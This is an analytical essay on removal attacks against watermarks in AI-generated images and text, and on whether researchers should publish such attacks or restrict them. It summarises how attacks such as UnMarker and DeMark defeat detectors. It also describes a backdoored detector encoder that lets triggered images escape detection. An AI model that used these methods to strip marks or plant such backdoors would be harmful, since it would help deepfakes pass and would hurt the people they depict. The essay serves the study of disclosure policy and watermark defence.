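# Publishing attacks on defensive watermarks: open release, restricted access and what the restrictions achieve

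## What is a defensive watermark, and why does a test of one also remove it?

A defensive watermark is a signal that the provider of a generative AI system puts into the images, text or audio the system produces. People cannot see or hear it, but a program called a detector can find it and so link the content to the provider. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the company's account of its own system.

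A defensive watermark is useful only if it survives attempts to remove it. Anyone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph has a reason to try, so researchers look for weak marks by building removal attacks, which alter marked content until the detector no longer finds the mark but keep the content usable. Anyone who has a copy of an attack can use it, so the researcher has to decide whether to publish it, how much of it, when and to whom. Security researchers call such work dual-use because the same knowledge can be used to protect or to harm.

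### How the mark goes in and comes out

Google's system for images uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one that carries the mark. The decoder, which serves as the detector, takes any picture and determines whether it carries the mark. Google trains the two together to tell marked from unmarked pictures even after everyday damage such as compression, resizing or cropping, and it limits how visibly a marked picture may differ from the original. That limit makes the problem hard, because a less visible mark is harder to find after damage and can hold less information.

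Other schemes add the mark during generation. For text, the usual approach slightly biases the model's choice of words, as *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) explains, and the detector looks for the resulting statistical pattern. Audio marks are embedded in the waveform and have to survive re-encoding. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes zero-bit marks, which signal only that they are present, from multi-bit marks, which carry a message such as the model's name.

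Several other things go by similar names. Provenance metadata, such as the records defined by the industry standard C2PA, is attached to the file. Gowal and colleagues note that it often gets lost by accident and that anyone can strip it on purpose. A visible logo shows exactly where the mark is, and deep-learning tools erase logos well. A protective perturbation is a small change to a picture that hinders AI training on it, like those added by the artists' tools Glaze and Nightshade. It has no detector, but publishing a way to undo it raises the same dilemma.

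Other programs guess whether content is AI-made by looking for telltale flaws. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a watermark detector has the advantage that its operator can often calculate how frequently it will raise a false alarm, because it searches for a pattern that somebody added deliberately.

### A 30-bit mark, worked through

Suppose the mark is a string of 30 bits. The detector reads 30 bits from any picture and counts how many match the provider's string. Each bit read from an unmarked picture has a 50% chance of matching, so an ordinary photograph scores about 15. The provider sets a threshold for how many matches count as a mark, and this determines the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly reports as marked. In practice, providers first choose the rate they can tolerate and then derive the threshold from it. *Secure and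 Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) gives this as the standard procedure.

Of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible strings, 768,212, or 0.07%, match the provider's string in 24 or more places. For 23 or more places, the share is 0.26%. A provider who wants fewer than one false alarm per thousand photographs therefore has to require at least 24 matches. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) run the same test on a 32-bit mark but allow a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so 23 matches are enough.

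If an attack leaves 64% of the bits correct, about 19 of the 30, the result is still clearly better than chance. But the detector reports no watermark, because 19 is below the threshold of 24. The provider could lower the threshold to 19, but then the detector would label one in ten ordinary photographs as AI-generated. The table shows this trade-off, assuming each bit survives the attack independently with a probability of 64%.

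| Matches required, of 30 | Unmarked pictures wrongly flagged | Attacked pictures still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10% | 61% |
| 21 | 2.1% | 32% |
| 23 | 0.26% | 10% |
| 24 | 0.07% | 5% |

An attacker only has to weaken the mark until it falls below the detection threshold, rather than erase it completely. Providers keep that threshold high to avoid false alarms, which makes the attacker's task easier.

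*DEMARK* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a removal attack on eight schemes, three of which use 30-bit marks. In one set of tests on a 30-bit scheme, the attack left 63.6% of the bits correct, and the detector still found the mark in 23.3% of the pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is well above the 5% in the table, probably because the damage is uneven and some pictures keep most of their bits.

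The coin-toss assumption about unmarked pictures can also fail. In *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking*, Iqbal (2026) ran the decoder of a well-known research scheme on 50 unmarked pictures, and it matched 58% of the bits. If every bit of a 30-bit mark had a 58% chance of matching, 24 or more matches would occur in about 1% of unmarked pictures, roughly fourteen times the rate calculated from coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues distrust simulated error rates and instead measure theirs on large sets of pictures.

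### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

Song and colleagues sort earlier removal attacks into three families. Distortion attacks use ordinary edits such as compression or blurring, and tend to spoil the image before they defeat a modern watermark. Regeneration attacks degrade the image slightly and have a generative model redraw it. Adversarial attacks compute small changes that fool a particular detector, which usually requires access to that detector or a close imitation.

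Two recent attacks with striking results, UnMarker and DeMark, target the part of a picture's structure that has to hold the mark. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) argue in *UnMarker* that a detector can examine only the same finite set of features in every picture, and that the mark must suit any subject, stay unobtrusive and survive cropping and compression. They conclude that only the overall pattern of how gradually or abruptly pixel values change across the picture meets all these demands, and that an attacker can disturb this pattern without knowing which scheme the provider uses. DeMark exploits a different weakness in the compressed internal representation through which many schemes pass the picture and the mark together.

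How worrying a result is depends on what the attacker had to know. A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the scheme, while a black-box attacker has only marked pictures. In a query-free attack, the attacker also never submits pictures to the detector to see the results. Attacks that do use the detector are a separate problem, since the provider can restrict access to it. UnMarker and DeMark are both black-box and query-free.

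Kassis and Hengartner also assume that the attacker can rent powerful hardware for a short time but lacks the data and money to train a comparable image generator. The defence depends on this assumption, because someone who could train such a generator would not need the provider and so would never receive a watermarked picture.

Knowing which watermarking scheme was used may help an attacker less than one would expect. Erasing the Invisible, a 2024 removal contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, had two tracks. In the black-box track, the organisers kept the scheme secret to reflect the common industry practice of keeping watermark methods confidential. In the "beige-box" track, they told contestants which scheme had marked each picture but not its parameters. The same team won both. In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, Shamshad, Bakr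 and colleagues (2025) report that the detector still found the mark in 4.3% of their black-box pictures and 3.7% of their beige-box ones. The comparison is rough because each track used a different set of 300 pictures, but the team removed most of the black-box marks without being told the scheme.

### The tester's score is also the remover's

Kassis and Hengartner consider a removal successful if the detector no longer finds the mark and the picture keeps its quality and still resembles the marked version. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker with much the same goal.

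A defender who wants to know whether a mark is robust asks whether any change that leaves the picture looking the same will make the detector miss it. In the 30-bit example, the tester starts from a marked picture x and searches for a picture x′ such that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and m(x′) < 24,

where d measures the visible difference between the two pictures, ε is the largest difference a viewer would accept, and m counts the matching bits. If the search succeeds, the scheme has failed its test, and the tester now holds a picture without a detectable mark. A remover runs the same search and wants the same x′. An improvement in the search, whether it finds x′ more often or with less visible damage, makes the test more informative and the remover more useful by the same amount.

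Contest organisers have scored entries in this way for twenty years. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2008) describes a contest that ended in March 2006, in which the prize went to whoever made a detector miss the mark in three pictures with the least loss of image quality. The stated purpose of NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible* was to make watermarks more robust. Its judges scored entries on the same two measures an attacker would use to choose among them: how few marks the detector still found, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and how good the pictures still looked.

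Some tests reveal little that would help someone remove a mark. Checking whether a mark survives ordinary compression teaches a remover nothing, since every phone can compress a picture, and a test that needs the provider's secret key is of little use to outsiders. But researchers also learn little from such tests about the determined outsiders a provider has to worry about. To learn what those people could do, researchers have to work with only what they would have, which is marked pictures. An attack that works under those conditions will also work for an outsider. The same software can then test a mark or remove it, and the two uses differ only in who owns the pictures, who gave permission and what happens to the output.

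### What UnMarker and DeMark achieved

Kassis and Hengartner, who also posted their code, tested UnMarker on seven published schemes, and none kept a detection rate above 43%. The 2024 preprint of *UnMarker* reports results for 100 pictures per scheme. After the attack, detectors still found the mark in 0%, 0%, 4%, 11% and 31% of pictures for the five schemes that add an invisible layer, and in 40% and 43% for the two "semantic" schemes, which may alter a picture's content or texture.

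UnMarker's semantic results are important because they show that semantic marks offer much less protection than earlier work had suggested. Zhao and colleagues had proved that regeneration can remove any mark that changes the pixels by less than a certain amount, whatever detector the provider uses. They had also found that a semantic mark survived their attack, and had recommended that research and industry move towards semantic marks.

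Kassis and Hengartner overstate the result when they call a scheme useless once detection falls below 50%, on the ground that a random guess would do better. A coin toss would also flag half of all genuine photographs, whereas these detectors have false-positive rates of 1% to 2%. A detector that finds the mark in 43% of attacked pictures and 1% of unmarked ones still gives strong evidence when it reports a mark. The attack does make a negative result unreliable, because a picture with no detectable mark could be a photograph or a fake whose watermark somebody has removed.

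The seven schemes were all open-source research systems, because the commercial providers the team asked for access never replied. Claims about a commercial system, Google's SynthID, came later and through other channels. *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, a University of Waterloo press statement, lists SynthID among the systems on which the method worked more than half the time. United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense* repeats Kassis's statement to the news site The Register that SynthID's detection rate fell from 100% to around 21%. SynthID is not among the preprint's seven schemes, so these figures deserve less weight than the others. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) also found, in an independent re-test, that one of the two semantic results depends heavily on trimming the picture's edges.

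In the larger study, DeMark (January 2026), Song and colleagues used 2,000 pictures for each of six schemes that mark a finished picture and 500 for each of two that mark during generation. At a strict false-positive rate of 0.1%, DeMark reduced average detection from 100% to 32.9%, and the share of watermark bits read correctly fell to 64.7%. Three older kinds of attack left average detection at 73% to 77% on the same schemes. DeMark takes about half a second per picture, compared with up to five minutes for UnMarker.

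Results varied widely around the average. The most resistant of the eight schemes still had its mark detected in 58% to 68% of pictures, depending on the image collection. All eight were public, non-commercial schemes, and the pictures were at most 512 pixels on a side. Song and colleagues did not run UnMarker for comparison, but two schemes appear in both studies. UnMarker reduced detection on those two to 11% and 4%, while DeMark reduced it to 26% and 25%, even though the DeMark study used a stricter false-positive rate, which should have made the marks harder to detect. DeMark is newer, faster and more broadly tested, but it isn't clearly the stronger attack.

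Song and colleagues then tried three countermeasures. Enhancing the attacked picture before detection lowered the average detection rate on the four schemes concerned from 29.7% to 12.1%. Redesigning one scheme to resist this type of attack raised its detection rate from 25.1% to 35.8%, but made the mark less reliable even without an attack. Retraining another scheme's detector on attacked pictures raised its detection rate from 24.6% to 32.3%.

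Iqbal's November 2026 study is a little more encouraging for defenders. Iqbal put two different marks into each of 50 pictures and attacked them with UnMarker's two components, each aimed at one type of mark. After either component alone, one of the two marks remained easy to read. Using both components in sequence weakened both marks and reduced visible quality more, so layering makes removal harder but doesn't prevent it.

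### Who loses when a mark disappears, and who may want it gone

When a watermark is removed, the people depicted in a fake have the most to lose. Kassis and Hengartner point to political smear campaigns and non-consensual pornography, where a detectable mark could help the victim show that the picture is false. Viewers also lose a way to check what they see, and the provider loses the ability to trace abuse of its own system, which is one reason it adds a mark.

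Some people have legitimate reasons to remove a defensive watermark. Researchers do it to test the watermark. Providers may do it to replace an old mark with a new one, and one of the eight schemes in the DeMark study includes its own removal step for that purpose. Photographers would also want to remove the label from photographs wrongly flagged as AI-generated. At the 0.07% false-positive rate of the 30-bit example, a platform that scanned ten million ordinary photographs would mislabel about 7,000 of them.

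Privacy is a less obvious reason to remove a watermark. Gowal and colleagues want the hidden message to distinguish content from different actors. If a provider used it to identify individual users, a satirist or a dissident might not want to publish a picture that carries it. Kassis and Hengartner, and Song and colleagues, leave all these people out of their threat models, in which the person removing the mark always wants to spread a deepfake.

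## What do researchers who break watermarks release, and what do they withhold?

In 1998 Fabien Petitcolas, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn, computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, published *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, which described a free program called StirMark. Watermarks were then used to identify a picture's owner rather than to label AI-generated images. StirMark distorts a picture very slightly, about as much as printing and rescanning it would, and many of the marks then in use did not survive. The researchers offered it as a test of robustness, and later versions ran a fixed set of attacks so that developers could compare scores.

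A benchmark only works if everybody can run the same program, so StirMark had to be public. That also made it available to anyone who wanted to remove a watermark. Researchers who break defensive watermarks today face the same trade-off, but some now look for an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### The range of choices

Full release means that the paper and working code are open to everyone. Kassis and Hengartner did this with UnMarker. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) found that adding a second watermark to a picture often destroys the first, and they too released the paper and code in full. Lin and Juarez attacked Tree-Ring, a well-known semantic watermark, in *A Crack in the Bark* (USENIX Security 2025). They published the paper's artifact, meaning its code and data.

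Some researchers wait to release their code until a conference or journal has accepted the paper. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) withheld the code for *RLSpoofer* during review. Their attack forges watermarks by rewriting human text so that a detector attributes it to an AI provider. A delay like this may have little to do with preventing misuse, since researchers also wait to tidy their code or protect their lead over competitors.

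In a partial release, researchers publish their finding but withhold some of the code, settings or trained models. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, published their code but not the trained files it produces. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, say they are withholding their most damaging attack settings for 90 days so that the makers of the affected schemes can respond.

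A researcher can also offer code on request, as Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) did in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*. They promised to consider each request carefully but described no procedure for doing so. Vetted access is the formal version, in which somebody checks each applicant's identity and purpose and usually sets terms of use.

Finally, researchers can release nothing, or tell only the maker of the scheme about the attack. Neither choice produces a paper, so the literature cannot show how often this happens.

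The table compares eight papers chosen to show the range of practice, so it cannot be used to estimate how common each choice is. The last row is Li, Zhang and colleagues' (2026) benchmark of attacks on text watermarks, in *MarkSec*.

| Paper | Released | Held back | Reason or circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues, 2023 | Method and pseudocode | Code and trained models, available on request | To make attacks on real systems harder |
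| Kassis and Hengartner, *UnMarker* | Method and code | No restriction announced | To show that watermarks are a poor defence against deepfakes |
| Lin and Juarez, 2025 | Method and artifact | No restriction announced | The conference expects authors to share |
| Huang and colleagues, April 2026 | Method and training settings | Code, during review | Review under way |
| Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, May 2026 | Method; data and code, either publicly or on request | Strongest attack settings, for 90 days | To give the makers of the schemes time |
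| Bulychev and colleagues, May 2026 | Method and code | No restriction announced | Every component was already public |
| Liu and colleagues, August 2026 | Method and full code | Trained files ready for use | To limit abuse while keeping the research useful |
| Li and colleagues, September 2026 | Method; code release planned | Stolen watermark information, unless its terms allow release | To avoid handing out ready-made, high-risk files |

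All eight papers explain how the attack works. The more cautious researchers leave others to turn the explanation into a working tool, and the value of that restriction depends on how much work remains.

### What the withheld parts are worth

Liu and colleagues studied a dishonest supplier of image generators. To find a semantic mark, the detector first passes the picture through a neural network called an encoder. The supplier tampers with the encoder so that pictures carrying a faint secret pattern, the trigger, escape detection. Everything else works normally, so the supplier appears to comply with the law. On average, 94.6% of pictures with the trigger escaped, while the detector still found the mark in 94.4% of marked pictures without the trigger.

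Liu and colleagues state in their ethics section that they released no "attack-ready artifacts", meaning finished triggers and tampered encoders. In the next section, they release the full implementation, including the programs that create the triggers and train the encoders, with instructions for reproducing the main results. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore make the withheld files.

The restriction does nothing against the attacker whom the paper describes, a company that can build its own image generator and would want to tamper with its own encoder rather than download someone else's. But a finished trigger could be of some use to an ordinary user who has no training hardware and no link to a dishonest supplier. When Liu and colleagues read the pictures with a different, untampered encoder of the same design, the trigger still hid the mark in 30% to 35% of cases, and in 55%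 to 62% after further tuning. Holding the trigger back therefore makes sense, but it stops only people who cannot or will not run the published code.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva are less clear about what they withheld. They test whether watermarks and provenance records are reliable enough for courts, regulators and military commanders, and some of their tests use removal attacks. In their ethics statement, they say they notified the makers of the affected schemes and are withholding the exact settings that maximise removal in their three strongest tests. But they also write that one of the three uses an earlier team's attack with its default settings, and that another uses public reference code. The third combines these two. At most, then, they are withholding how they combined and tuned two attacks that were already public.

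Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva are no clearer about the rest of their material. On the first page they offer the data and code "on reasonable request". In the introduction they describe the entire pipeline as public, including the attack parameters, and near the end they list the same parameters among the supplementary files. This makes it hard for readers who want to respect the restriction to tell what it covers.

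Lukas and colleagues withheld more, putting neither their code nor their trained models online. Their attack reduced detection to 6.3% or less on each of five watermarking schemes and took under one hour of computing on a single graphics processor. The paper includes pseudocode for the attack, a step-by-step outline that a specialist can turn into a program, so the restriction mainly affects people who lack that skill.

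Withholding attack code also affects defenders. Lukas and colleagues write that every future watermarking method should be tested against their attacks. A developer who takes this advice has to ask them for the code or rebuild it, and a rebuilt attack may be weaker than the original. A watermark could then pass the test even though the original attack would have removed it. StirMark's makers avoided this problem by giving everyone the same program.

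In text watermarking, the most sensitive item may be information rather than code. An attacker who studies enough of a model's output can partly reconstruct which words the watermark favours, then reuse the reconstruction on other texts. Li and colleagues call such reconstructions "recovered artifacts" and exclude them from their planned release unless the redistribution terms allow it. This condition is mostly about licensing, but in their ethics appendix they also warn against gathering ready-made, high-risk material in one place.

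Their own results show that someone who only wants to remove a watermark gains little from the information recovered about it. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector missed the watermark and the text remained acceptable. Across four settings of one scheme, the best removal attack that used the recovered information succeeded in 60% to 83% of cases. The best general rewriting tool, which uses no information about the watermark, succeeded in 59% to 80%. The specialised attack did clearly better in one setting, but in the other three the difference was no more than three percentage points.

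Recovered information helps someone forging a watermark much more than someone removing one. Li and colleagues tested two forging methods. One produced text that the detector accepted as watermarked in 98% to 100% of cases, and 47% to 64% of the outputs were also of acceptable quality. The other almost never fooled the detector. The tests were small, with 100 texts per setting, but they suggest that protecting recovered information matters more for preventing forgeries that could falsely implicate people than for preventing watermark removal.

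RLSpoofer also gives a competent engineer most of what is needed to rebuild its attack, even without the code. Huang and colleagues print the training settings for each combination of model and watermark, and they built the attack on a public software library. With only 100 training examples, a small language model learned to forge six kinds of watermark. It succeeded 36% to 62% of the time when the forgery also had to preserve the text's meaning. On the watermark where it reached 62%, an earlier method trained on 10,000 examples reached 6%.

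### Whether the promised material appeared

UnMarker, *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* and the backdoor attack were published with their code, so there is little to follow up. Three of the other teams made promises about the future, but their wording makes those promises hard to check.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva set a 90-day period for releasing their settings but give no starting date. If the period began on 23 July 2026, the submission date on the manuscript, it ended on 21 October and the settings should now be public. Li and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they "intend to release" their framework, but gave no date. Lukas and colleagues did not publish criteria for granting requests or commit to reporting how many they granted. It is unclear whether any of the three groups did what it said it would.

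A simple remedy would be to print the release date and the web address where the material will appear, even if the page is empty until then. Security researchers who set a disclosure deadline for a software company usually give the exact date, so anyone can check whether they kept to it.

### An open contest

Nils Lukas, who led the 2023 paper, was later on the team that won Erasing the Invisible, the watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS 2024. This was a much more open kind of testing, in which the organisers invited strangers to break watermarks and rewarded those who did it best.

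A contest has some advantages over a single paper as a way of handling dual-use work. The organisers supply the pictures, so nobody needs to attack a real provider or use a real victim's image. They can also decide how much each attacker knows, as these organisers did by naming the scheme in one track and keeping it secret in the other. Everyone faced the same detector and the same measures of picture quality, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate papers with different set-ups.

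Shamshad and colleagues won both tracks of the contest and published a description of their methods, which the organisers could not keep private. The description showed defenders how weak the watermarks were, but it also showed would-be attackers how the team had removed them. The organisers had accepted this trade-off in advance, whereas a researcher who unexpectedly discovers a strong attack has to decide afterwards whether to accept it, often with a conference deadline approaching.

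Bulychev and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that attackers who know the scheme remove marks much more effectively. The winning team's results hardly support this, since it removed almost as many marks without knowing the scheme. For *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev and colleagues also built a program that correctly identified, 88% to 95% of the time, which of eight schemes had marked a picture. The more an attacker gains from knowing the scheme, the more dangerous it is to publish such a program.

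### What conferences and journals require

Conference rules partly shape these decisions. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, introduced an open-science policy for its 2025 meeting. The policy expects authors to share artifacts such as attack code by default, and to explain why if they cannot. The conference also requires a discussion of ethics, which makes authors consider who might misuse the code.

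The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues had to meet both an ethics requirement and an open-science requirement. Its ethics section covers the people affected, the good and bad effects on each group, the precautions taken, and separate justifications for doing the research and for publishing it. Its open-science section lists what they released. Withholding the trained files gave them a precaution to report in the ethics section, and publishing the code that makes those files gave them a reproducible artifact for the open-science section. They may well have chosen this split on its merits, but it is also the easiest way to meet both requirements.

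Sharing by default lets reviewers run an attack instead of taking its success rate on trust. This matters because an exaggerated attack can persuade providers to abandon a watermark that works. Sharing also gives developers of new schemes something to test against. But the default requires researchers who want to withhold something to explain why, and a young researcher who needs the publication has little incentive to argue with the committee about it.

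The policy allows exceptions, and danger to the public is an obvious reason to claim one. An author could also give reviewers private access to code that the public does not get. This would let reviewers check the results, but it would not help developers who later want to run the attack themselves.

Journals create similar pressure. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva filled in a reproducibility checklist for an IEEE journal on information forensics and security, with headings for the settings, the training procedure and the division of the data. They also archived the random seeds and a software image that they say reproduces their main results. Those results include the removal attacks, so the archive must contain either the attacked files or enough information to recreate them, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the attack settings secret. The contradictions in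 their paper seem to have arisen because they wrote one passage for readers who want to reproduce the work and another for readers who worry about misuse, and nobody compared the two.

### How researchers weigh the risk

Most of the researchers who explain their decision conclude that publication does more good than harm. Very few offer evidence for it.

Liu and colleagues have the most elaborate ethics section of the eight. They list a benefit and a harm for each of four groups, from regulators to ordinary users, then state that the benefits outweigh the risks. They don't estimate how many dishonest suppliers might use the attack, how soon one would have thought of it anyway, or how quickly honest auditors could adopt the recommended safeguards. The list is a useful reminder of who could get hurt, but it gives no argument for the conclusion that a reader could dispute.

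Liu and colleagues also write in their ethics section that they worked only offline, on local systems, and did not test on large deployed services. But in one experiment they posted pictures with the trigger on the social network X and downloaded them again to see whether the trigger had survived. The posts probably harmed nobody, but the inconsistency suggests that reviewers read the ethics section less closely than the results.

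Bulychev and colleagues argue that publishing their attack adds only a "marginal increase in misuse risk" because every component was already public, which others can check. Their argument depends on counterfactual availability, which is how easily a misuser could have got the same ability without the paper. It works well for the main attack, since anyone can download a watermarking program and apply it to a picture that already has a mark.

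The argument that a tool is already available works less well for the program that identifies schemes. Bulychev and colleagues describe the program as the first of its kind, to their knowledge, and two of the three kinds of misuse they list depend on it: choosing an attack to suit the scheme, and checking, without access to the provider's detector, whether a removal has succeeded. They reasonably point out that the program was easy to train, on 500 pictures for each scheme, and that providers could use it to check their own marks. But showing that a program is easy to build is weaker than showing that it is already available, and they did not measure how long an outsider would need to build it or how much it would help.

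In their ethics appendix, Li and colleagues call the recovery of reusable watermark information the most dangerous part of the field. They report those attacks separately so that nobody reads the benchmark as a ranking of the best removal tools. They also found that such information adds little to removal but can make forgery very effective. The appendix does not mention this finding, which would have given them a concrete basis for deciding which files to release.

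For better evidence, a team could run a simple test by giving the paper, without the code, to a programmer outside the group and recording how long the programmer takes to rebuild the attack. If rebuilding takes an afternoon, withholding the code protects almost nobody, but if it takes two months, the restriction might be worth the trouble it causes defenders. None of the teams that explained a decision to withhold reports such a test. Teams that offer code on request could also publish the number of requests and refusals.

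The reasons for releasing or withholding an attack can also become outdated. In 2023 Lukas and colleagues wrote that their attacks had no known security impact because watermarking was still experimental and users could not yet rely on it. Google had already announced its image watermark, but few people outside the company depended on it. Google has since marked billions of images, and the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of generative systems to mark their output. Even in 2023, the lack of reliance on watermarks was a better reason to release the code than to withhold it, and it no longer supports either choice. If someone asks Lukas and colleagues for the code now, their answer should depend on how people currently use watermarks.

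## Does publishing an attack help defenders or attackers more?

Security researchers have debated this question for decades, mostly about software flaws, and people who attack watermarks have borrowed their arguments and much of their vocabulary. Unlike the watermark debate, the software debate has data on what attackers and companies did after somebody published a flaw.

### The case for openness

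The oldest argument for publishing comes from military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers have since extended this principle to most kinds of protection, and they use "security through obscurity" as an insult for products that are safe only while outsiders don't understand them. Advocates of openness apply the same standard to watermarks. They argue that a watermark was never secure if it lasts only because nobody has published a way to remove it, and that it is better for the provider to learn this from a researcher than from a forger.

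Kerckhoffs's principle supports publishing attacks less directly than people often assume. Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows how their system works, but he did not claim that informing the enemy is harmless. An army that discovers its cipher is broken has good reason to keep quiet until it has a new one. The winners of Erasing the Invisible did almost as well without knowing the watermarking scheme, which suggests that providers gain little by keeping their schemes secret. This is a reason to publish the scheme, but publishing an attack on it needs further justification.

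A good reason to publish an attack is that it can correct false confidence in a watermark. Suppose a newspaper treats a picture without a watermark as probably genuine. A forger who can remove the mark then benefits from that trust, and the newspaper would be better off with no watermark. It needs to know about the attack even if nobody can repair the mark. Before the UnMarker attack was published, Zhao and colleagues had recommended semantic watermarks as the safer choice, and a provider who followed that advice had little public reason to doubt it.

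Advocates also want researchers to release code so that others can check the result and defend against the attack. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) argues for this in research on attacks against language software, where 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers were "functionally closed-source". Without the code, well-meaning engineers have to rebuild an attack before they can defend against it, and a malicious reader may take advantage of the delay.

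Publicity also puts pressure on whoever can repair the flaw. A company that alone knows about a flaw can postpone the repair, and its customers don't know to complain. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this formally. In the model, a public body decides how long a software company may keep a flaw quiet, and the company decides when to issue the repair. The length of the quiet period influences when the company issues the repair, so the public body can use disclosure to reduce the total cost to society.

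Some people in AI go further and treat danger itself as a reason to publish. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he acknowledged the danger but argued that it made openness more important, because researchers need the tools to guard against abuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) cite the episode in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* as an example of AI researchers importing arguments from computer security.

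### The case for restraint

Supporters of restraint usually concede that a skilled and determined attacker will manage without help, but they worry about everybody else. Discovering an attack takes a researcher and turning a paper into a working program takes an engineer, but running the program takes hardly any skill. People who only run other people's attacks, known in security as "script kiddies", far outnumber researchers. For example, someone who wants to humiliate a former partner with a fake picture might well download a program, but will not write one from a paper.

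Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and released a version of GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's delayed release was futile because any malicious person could do the same. Their work showed that the delay would not stop people who can train a language model, but few supporters of restraint would have disputed that, and such people are a very small part of the public.

Restricting publication is also more appealing when defenders can do little with the information. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible. Blaze had followed the habits of computer security, but the only complete fix was to give up master keys, and somebody had to change the locks by hand in each building.

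### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, applied to watermarks

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, used cases like the master key to argue that a good publication policy for one field may be a bad one for another. Their framework compares how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so a researcher could accept that a paper helps attackers more and still have good reasons to publish it. Also, not everyone who defeats a protection is a wrongdoer. For instance, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, defend protesters who trick facial recognition.

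**Counterfactual availability**, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession", depends on whether attackers could discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from each other. Another researcher might also soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard that possibility and ask what they would want the whole field to do. They apply the same reasoning to the excuse that a paper adds little to the existing literature, which is close to the argument Bulychev and colleagues made for releasing *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*. This reasoning is a fair answer to the claim that a rival will publish next year, but it goes too far where the components are already public, since no new policy can withdraw them.

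Some watermark attacks are much easier than others to discover without a published paper. Anyone can run a picture through a public image generator and see whether the mark survives, but it took specialists to come up with the ideas behind UnMarker and DeMark. Among defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe expect large technology companies to be the most likely to discover a weakness on their own, so Google may learn less from an attack paper than a small provider would, or than a newspaper that would never have tested the mark.

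**Ability to use the work** covers whether attackers will read a publication, understand it and have whatever else they need. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a release: a new insight helps people who were nearly expert enough to have it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained models help those who can't afford the computing. Once code for removing watermarks is public, many people fall in the zone, because they already have the picture and can try as often as needed without anyone noticing, whereas a hacker has to reach somebody else's computer. Hardware excludes a few people from using UnMarker, which needs a powerful graphics processor, but fewer from using DeMark, which is much faster.

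**Effort put into defence** is the number of people who will start work on a solution because of the publication. UnMarker has done reasonably well by this measure. In academic follow-ups, Iqbal tested layered marks against it and another team re-tested its results. But the commercial providers that UnMarker's team approached never replied, and outsiders cannot see whether they changed anything.

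Watermarks do worst on **whether a fix exists**. A software patch usually removes the flaw completely, but the countermeasures Song and colleagues tried against DeMark recovered at most a small part of the lost detection. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is superficial or fundamental, and Zhao and colleagues proved that it is fundamental for marks that change the pixels only slightly. Nobody has proved this for every possible mark, so someone may still find a good fix, but a researcher who publishes today cannot count on one.

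A fix spreads more easily when fewer people have to act. Fixing a watermark is more like updating a website than replacing door locks, because a provider that runs its own generator and detector can replace both without asking users to install anything. The new watermark doesn't protect pictures already in circulation, however, and models that people download and run on their own computers are harder to update.

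Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This argument applies only partly to watermarks, because they protect people's habit of believing photographs but are software that a provider can change.

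### A worked timeline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher discovers a removal attack on day 0. If the researcher keeps it secret, attackers find it on day 200 and the provider has a fix on day 500. If the researcher publishes, attackers have a working version on day 10, but the provider hurries and has a fix on day 120. Publishing then cuts the time attackers can use the attack before a fix exists from 300 days to 110, because it speeds up the fix more than it speeds up the attackers.

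| | Attackers have it | Fix arrives | Exposed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept secret | Day 200 | Day 500 | 300 |
| Published | Day 10 | Day 120 | 110 |
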